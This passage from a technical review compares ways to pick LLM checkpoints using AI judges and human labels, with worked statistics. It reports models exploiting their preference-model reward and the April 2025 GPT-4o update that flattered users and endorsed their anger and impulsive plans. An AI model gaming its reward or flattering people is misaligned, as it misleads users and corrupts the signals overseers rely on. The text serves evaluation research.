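|---|---|---|
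| 32 | 9.85 | 10.14 |
| 64 | 11.18 | 11.40 |
| 128 | 12.33 | 12.62 |
| 256 | 13.40 | 13.65 |

The last checkpoint scored higher at every *N*, so the rule failed to select the better checkpoint even according to the judge it uses. Sampling noise on the test prompts is unlikely to explain this, because the paper's two evaluations of step 450 for another method, where the rule selected that checkpoint, differ by no more than 0.03. The validation set may have been too small for a reliable choice, or the average of the ten best answers may favour a different checkpoint from the single best answer.

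The choice of checkpoint also affected the paper's main comparison. With selected checkpoints, the new training method beat GRPO by 1.34 points at *N* = 128. With both methods at step 450, it led by 0.99 points. GRPO scored 0.28 points higher at step 450 than at its selected checkpoint, so about a fifth of the 1.34-point lead came from choosing a worse checkpoint for GRPO.

The researchers also used DeepSeek-v4 Pro as an outside judge to compare the two methods' answers, presented in random order. It preferred the new method on 61% of 250 prompts, whereas the preference model used in training had favored it on 78%. The outside comparison confirms the direction of the result but not its size. Either the new method exploited the preference model to some extent, or random errors in DeepSeek's judgments reduced the measured lead. The comparison doesn't validate the selection rule because it covered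 methods rather than checkpoints. A further experiment with a different preference model doesn't validate the rule either, because that model again supplied both the reward and the evaluation.

#### Uncertainty-guided selection

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* also selects checkpoints by their training reward, but only on the recent prompts where the model was least certain. It measures uncertainty on each prompt as the average negative log-probability per token over eight answers. The reward came from checking mathematical answers, so the results show how well a training reward can guide selection under favourable conditions, with no learned judge to exploit.

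The researchers trained three models with up to a billion parameters on three sets of problems, saving ten checkpoints per run and repeating each run with three random seeds. They tested the selected checkpoints on four separate mathematics benchmarks. They report that the uncertainty-guided rule was best or tied for best in 20 of 36 comparisons. The next table averages the published results over models and training sets and gives the difference from the last checkpoint in percentage points.

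| Selection rule | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training reward | +0.7 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Reward on a validation set | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Uncertainty-guided | +1.5 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +2.8 |

Choosing checkpoints by average training reward did slightly worse overall than keeping the last checkpoint, even though this reward measured correctness. The uncertainty-guided rule did better, but its two large gains, on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, are the least reliable. The team used MATH-500 to decide what share of prompts to count as hard, so it is not an independent test of the rule. AMC 2023 has only 50 problems, so each is worth two points. On the other two benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.2 points.

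### Repeated use of the same judge

Developers usually use a judge repeatedly, for example to compare data mixtures, then learning rates, then checkpoints, and then again for the next version. Fifty rounds with 16 candidates each can reveal up to 50 × ln 16, or about 139 nats, of information about the judge's errors. The limit on inflation grows with the square root of this information, so it rises from 2.4*s* for one round to almost 17*s* for fifty. This is a worst case, and Hu and Tang's experiments suggest that actual inflation is usually much lower. In their experiments, it levelled off at a modest value with 256 selection questions.

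Using new prompts in every round prevents lucky scores from accumulating, but it doesn't remove the judge's biases. If the judge scores warm answers higher, each round tends to keep the data mixture or setting that produces slightly warmer answers, and the next round starts from there. After enough rounds, the model may be as well adapted to the judge as if it had been trained on the judge's scores, even though each choice selected only weakly for them.

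Collecting new human comparisons and retraining the preference model is a more thorough remedy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated its value for reinforcement learning. If the total distance *d* is split into *k* equal stages with a new preference model for each, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score is

$$R = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d + \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln k)$$

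Four stages instead of one would add $1.4\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$. The researchers derived this figure from their curve but did not test it. The figure assumes that the distances of the stages add up, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many stages. Retraining helps only as far as the new comparisons correct the old model's errors. If the labelers like the warm tone, the next preference model will learn to reward it again.

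### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well on several measures of approval, but it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

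Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

- Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy.
- In comparisons with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It used several signals to decide whether to release a model, rather than one preference model to choose among checkpoints.

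The training reward connects this case to the experiments above. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The user comparisons before release also depended on people's immediate reactions, so a model that had learned to please users in the moment could do well on both the reward and the comparisons. The testers' impressions were the only evidence from a different source.

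## Selection procedures that check the judge

The simplest check on a learned judge is a second judge. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used two LLM judges to choose the models that would write their synthetic training data. They fine-tuned small models to rewrite web documents, for example as tutorials or tables, and varied the learning rate and number of epochs. For each model size, 6 to 12 candidates rewrote the same 100 documents in four styles.

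The judges, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7, compared pairs of rewrites of the same document. Some pairs had one rewrite from a candidate and one from SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model used as the reference, and others had rewrites from two candidates. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, which cancels any general advantage of coming first.

The team converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, a scale that originated in chess. If a candidate has the rating $R_c$ and the reference has $R_0$, the candidate's expected win rate is

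$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_0 - R_c)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. The ratings put all candidates on one scale, so the judges didn't have to compare every pair. A candidate's final score is the average of its expected win rates against the reference under the two judges. If one judge rates it 100 points below the reference and the other rates it 200 below, the win rates are 36% and 24%, and the score is 30%.

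The scores separated good settings from poor ones but did not separate the best settings from each other. Among the 837-million-parameter candidates, scores ranged from 20.9% to 32.5%. The three best 3-billion-parameter candidates were within 0.4 points of each other. At 1 billion parameters, the team used a candidate that scored 0.7 points below the top one, and the two candidates' confidence intervals overlapped.

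A selection method can only choose among the candidates it is given. In a further experiment, the team trained another 1-billion-parameter rewriter with SFT followed by DPO, without using a judge to select it. In all 15 comparisons, models trained partly or entirely on its rewrites had a lower loss than those that used the judge-selected rewriter. The two recipes differed in more than the selection, so this doesn't mean that the judges chose badly. But a more useful rewriter existed outside their set of candidates.

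### Agreement between judges with shared errors

GLM-5.2 had also written the examples on which Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their candidates, so it may have favoured rewrites in its own style. Averaging its scores with MiniMax's halves the effect of such a bias if MiniMax doesn't share it, but doesn't reduce the effect if both judges have the same bias.

Agreement alone can't show whether two judges are accurate. Suppose each judge is right on 75% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, and 90% of those shared verdicts are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every pair, but only 75% of the verdicts are right. Two perfect judges would also agree on every pair.

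Judges from different companies may not be independent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites earlier research reporting that judges from different model families err in the same direction, although its own experiments used only one family.

Shared errors also limit how much additional judges can reduce noise. If each of $m$ judges has an error with variance $s^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

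$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With $\rho$ = 0.6, a second judge reduces the standard error by 11%. Even an unlimited number of judges would reduce it by only 23%.

The same formula applies to an ensemble, in which a developer puts the scores of several preference models on a common scale and averages them. Averaging several versions of one preference model should reduce the instability that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found when they retrained theirs, but all the versions are trained on the same comparisons and can learn the same preference for length. Adding a model trained on other data, as Meta did for Llama 2, is more likely to offset such shared errors. The evidence for using ensembles to select checkpoints is indirect, since neither project measured whether an ensemble chose better checkpoints than a single preference model.

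### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can measure the judge's error and subtract it instead of looking for a better judge. Prediction-powered inference does this with a small set of human labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the human labels correct the systematic error, while the much larger number of judge verdicts reduces the random error.

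The judge evaluates all $N$ prompts, and people evaluate a random subset $S$ of $n$ prompts. With $J_i$ for the judge's verdict on prompt $i$ and $H_i$ for the human one, both 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the corrected win rate is

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(H_i - J_i)$$

Suppose the judge gives a checkpoint a win rate of 58% on 2,000 prompts. On a random 200 of them, human raters give it 52% and the judge gives it 57%. The judge therefore overestimates the win rate by about five points, and the corrected estimate for all 2,000 prompts is 53%.

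Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 prompts with human labels. If people and the judge agree on 150 of them, the five-point correction has a standard error of 3.5 points. The judge's 58% has a standard error of only 1.1 points, so running the judge on thousands more prompts would barely reduce the total uncertainty.

At this level of agreement, the correction removes the bias but makes the estimate no more precise than the human labels alone, which also have a standard error of 3.5 points. A weight on the judge's contribution improves this:

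$$\hat w = \bar H_S + \lambda\,(\bar J_N - \bar J_S)$$

$\bar H_S$ and $\bar J_S$ are the human and judge win rates on the subset, and $\bar J_N$ is the judge's win rate on all prompts. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best $\lambda$ is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. In the example it is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 52.5%.

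The table uses the win rates from the example and varies how often people and the judge agree. The last column gives the number of human labels needed for the same precision without a judge.

| Agreement | Standard error, people only | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 210 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 260 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 480 |

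In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. With such a judge, 200 labels with correction are worth at most 400 without it. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. Developers of small models can use a much stronger model as the judge, but no such model is available to the developer of the strongest one.

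An alternative correction uses the judge's two error rates. In the example with 75% agreement, suppose the judge recognizes 84 of the 104 human-labeled wins and 66 of the 96 losses. Correcting the judge's 58% win rate on all prompts for these errors gives a true win rate of 54%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and derived conditions under which prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples.

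Some methods try to remove a bias without human labels, for example by adjusting scores for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this adjustment helped when the reference verdicts did not share the judge's preference for length, but hurt on a set of summaries where people also scored longer ones higher. It also hurt slightly on a set of chat answers ranked by GPT-4, where the method found 52% of the two best answers, down from 58%.

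Only judge errors that differ between checkpoints can change the choice, so it is more efficient to correct the comparison by having both people and the judge compare the two checkpoints' answers directly. A developer shouldn't reuse a correction measured on an earlier checkpoint, because the judge's error can change as answers get longer or change style.

### Listwise ranking and stability

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that grading answers one at a time can miss small differences, while the number of possible pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of candidates. Listwise ranking, in which the judge orders several answers at once, is a compromise. Xu, Li and Salas (2026) use it in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* for models that answer questions about images.

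The procedure starts by grading answers separately to eliminate the weakest checkpoints. The judge then ranks the remaining four to six checkpoints' answers to each question. It compares near-ties in pairs, and people check a small share of the cases that are still uncertain.

A Borda count converts the rankings into scores. In a common version, the best of five answers gets four points, the next gets three, and the worst gets none. A checkpoint's average score divided by four is its average win rate against the other candidates. Each ranking of five answers gives ten pairwise results from a single judgment, although they are not independent.

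The winner of a Borda count can also depend on which other candidates are in the list. Suppose the judge ranks three checkpoints A, B, C on 60% of prompts and B, C, A on the rest. A beats B on 60% of prompts, but B has the higher average Borda score, 1.4 against 1.2. If the developer had removed C first, A would have won. Comparing the finalists in pairs guards against this.

To measure stability, the researchers repeated the ranking on random subsets of 500 to 800 examples from a total of about 2,400.

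| Method | Consistency of the top choice | Average confidence that one checkpoint beats another |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grades | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Listwise ranking | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Pairwise comparison of finalists | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Confidence here means the share of subsets in which the same checkpoint comes out ahead. The comparison in the last row is easier because fewer candidates remain. Rankings also became more stable when the team removed images with text that people couldn't read. The share of checkpoint pairs that changed order between subsets fell from 32.5% to 11.2%.

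A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a judge that always preferred the longest answer would choose the same checkpoint in almost every subset. Xu and colleagues conclude that their method agrees best with human judgment, but their tables contain no human ratings. They also report that subsampling predicts ranking stability better than ordinary confidence intervals do, but they used subsampling to measure that stability.

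If people review only the cases in which the judge has low confidence, they miss those in which it is confidently wrong. A random subset, as in prediction-powered inference, would include some of them.

The confidence figure also depends on the size of the subsets, so it isn't the probability that a checkpoint is better. A checkpoint that wins 52% of 2,400 comparisons would come out ahead in about 88% of random subsets of 650, and less often in smaller ones.

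For scores that vary widely between prompts, the researchers propose replacing the average with

$$S = P_{50} - \beta(P_{50} - P_{20}) + \gamma(P_{80} - P_{50})$$

where $P_{20}$, $P_{50}$ and $P_{80}$ are percentiles of a checkpoint's scores. A larger $\beta$ penalizes weak answers more heavily. In their tests, this raised ranking stability from 0.76 to 0.85. However, the formula ignores how bad the worst answers are. If a checkpoint already fails on 15% of prompts, making those answers much worse doesn't change any of the three percentiles.

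### Minimum requirements fixed in advance

Rare but serious failures need their own test, which a checkpoint must pass regardless of its average score. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe such a rule for a Tamil and English chat model. Before the pilot runs for their final model, they decided that a checkpoint had to meet these requirements:

- Its translation score was no more than one point below that of an earlier preview model, in both directions.
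- It made no mistakes in tests of its identity and of its replies to users in crisis.
- It used tools at least as well as the preview model.

An LLM judge assigned the chat scores. Among the checkpoints that passed, the team would take the earliest one within two points of the best chat score.

An earlier run shows why the translation requirement was useful. The judge rated 44.5 of the resulting model's 100 chat replies usable, against 40.5 for the preview model, so someone choosing by chat quality alone would have picked the model from this run. But its English-to-Tamil translation score, which measures overlap in short character sequences with a reference translation, was 47.6, against 54.3 for the preview model. The team rejected it and gave translation a much larger share of the next run's training data. The translation score rose to 56.9, though the team also changed other parts of the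 training.

No checkpoint of the final run met every requirement. From step 700 to the last step, 1,029, the checkpoints failed only one identity item, by accepting a user's false claim that the model had earlier called itself Gemma. The team waived this item, chose step 700 and reported the waiver. Because the rule was written down, readers can see what the team changed and which fault remains in the model.

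Rules that allow no mistakes are hard to satisfy. The identity and crisis tests had 25 items in total, and a checkpoint with an independent 98% chance of passing each item would pass all 25 only 60% of the time. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to fail the same items, so more candidates may not help. A rule should therefore state in advance what to do if no checkpoint passes, such as keep the previous model.

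The two-point margin on chat quality was small compared with the variation in the judge's grades. In four passes over the same 100 replies from the preview model, the judge rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 usable. Kumaresan and colleagues therefore recommend averaging several passes and comparing only models graded together.

The judge's ratings also differed from a person's preferences in an earlier choice between epochs. The judge rated 52 replies usable after the first epoch and 45 after the third. One of the authors, a native Tamil speaker, compared replies from the two epochs blind and preferred the third epoch on 17 prompts and the first on 8. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the team continued from the third and last epoch.

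After choosing step 700, the team tested it on 100 held-out prompts. The measure was net preference, the share of judgments in favour of step 700 minus the share against it. The team required a lead of at least 10 points, with a 95% interval above zero, over both the preview model and the run with the weaker translation. Step 700 led the preview model by 30 points but led the other run by only 3, with an interval from −12.5 to 18.5. It therefore failed the test, but the team released it anyway and disclosed the failure. In a later comparison on the same prompts, the judge had no clear preference between step 700 and the last checkpoint.

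### Keeping the final checkpoint or averaging weights

That last result resembles what Chang and colleagues found on short-answer tasks, where selection did not clearly beat keeping the final checkpoint. Another alternative is to average the weights of several checkpoints:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for all the weights of checkpoint $i$. Averaging produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. It can cancel some of the random movement in the weights between training steps. Averaging should matter less when the learning rate falls close to zero, because the last checkpoints are then nearly identical.

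In *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, Yu and Choi (2025) averaged checkpoints of a 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA, giving more weight to those with a lower training loss or from later steps. Their best averaged model had a combined score of 22.8% on two mathematics benchmarks, compared with 22.4% for the final checkpoint.

This gain is too small to be convincing. Yu and Choi tried many averages and reported the best on the same benchmarks they used to find it, so selection bias probably inflates the result. They also evaluated some checkpoints twice on different hardware, and one score changed from 21.7% to 22.3%, which is more than the reported gain. In a preference-training run, their best average again scored slightly above the final checkpoint, but every model they made with three more complex merging methods scored below it.

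The procedures also differ greatly in cost. The table assumes ten checkpoints and 500 prompts, and leaves out the final test on new prompts.

| Procedure | Answers generated | LLM judgments | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the final checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One judge, fixed reference answers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Two judges, both orders, fixed reference answers | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
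| Separate grades, then listwise ranking of the best five | 5,000 | 5,500 | 0 |
| Final checkpoint against one alternative, with human correction | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |

The comparison in the last row suits an averaged model well. If the developer decides in advance which checkpoints to average, there is only one alternative to test and no selection bias from picking the best of many. With 200 human labels and 75% agreement between people and the judge, the standard error would still be about three points, so the averaged model would need a win rate of about 56% to show a clear advantage.
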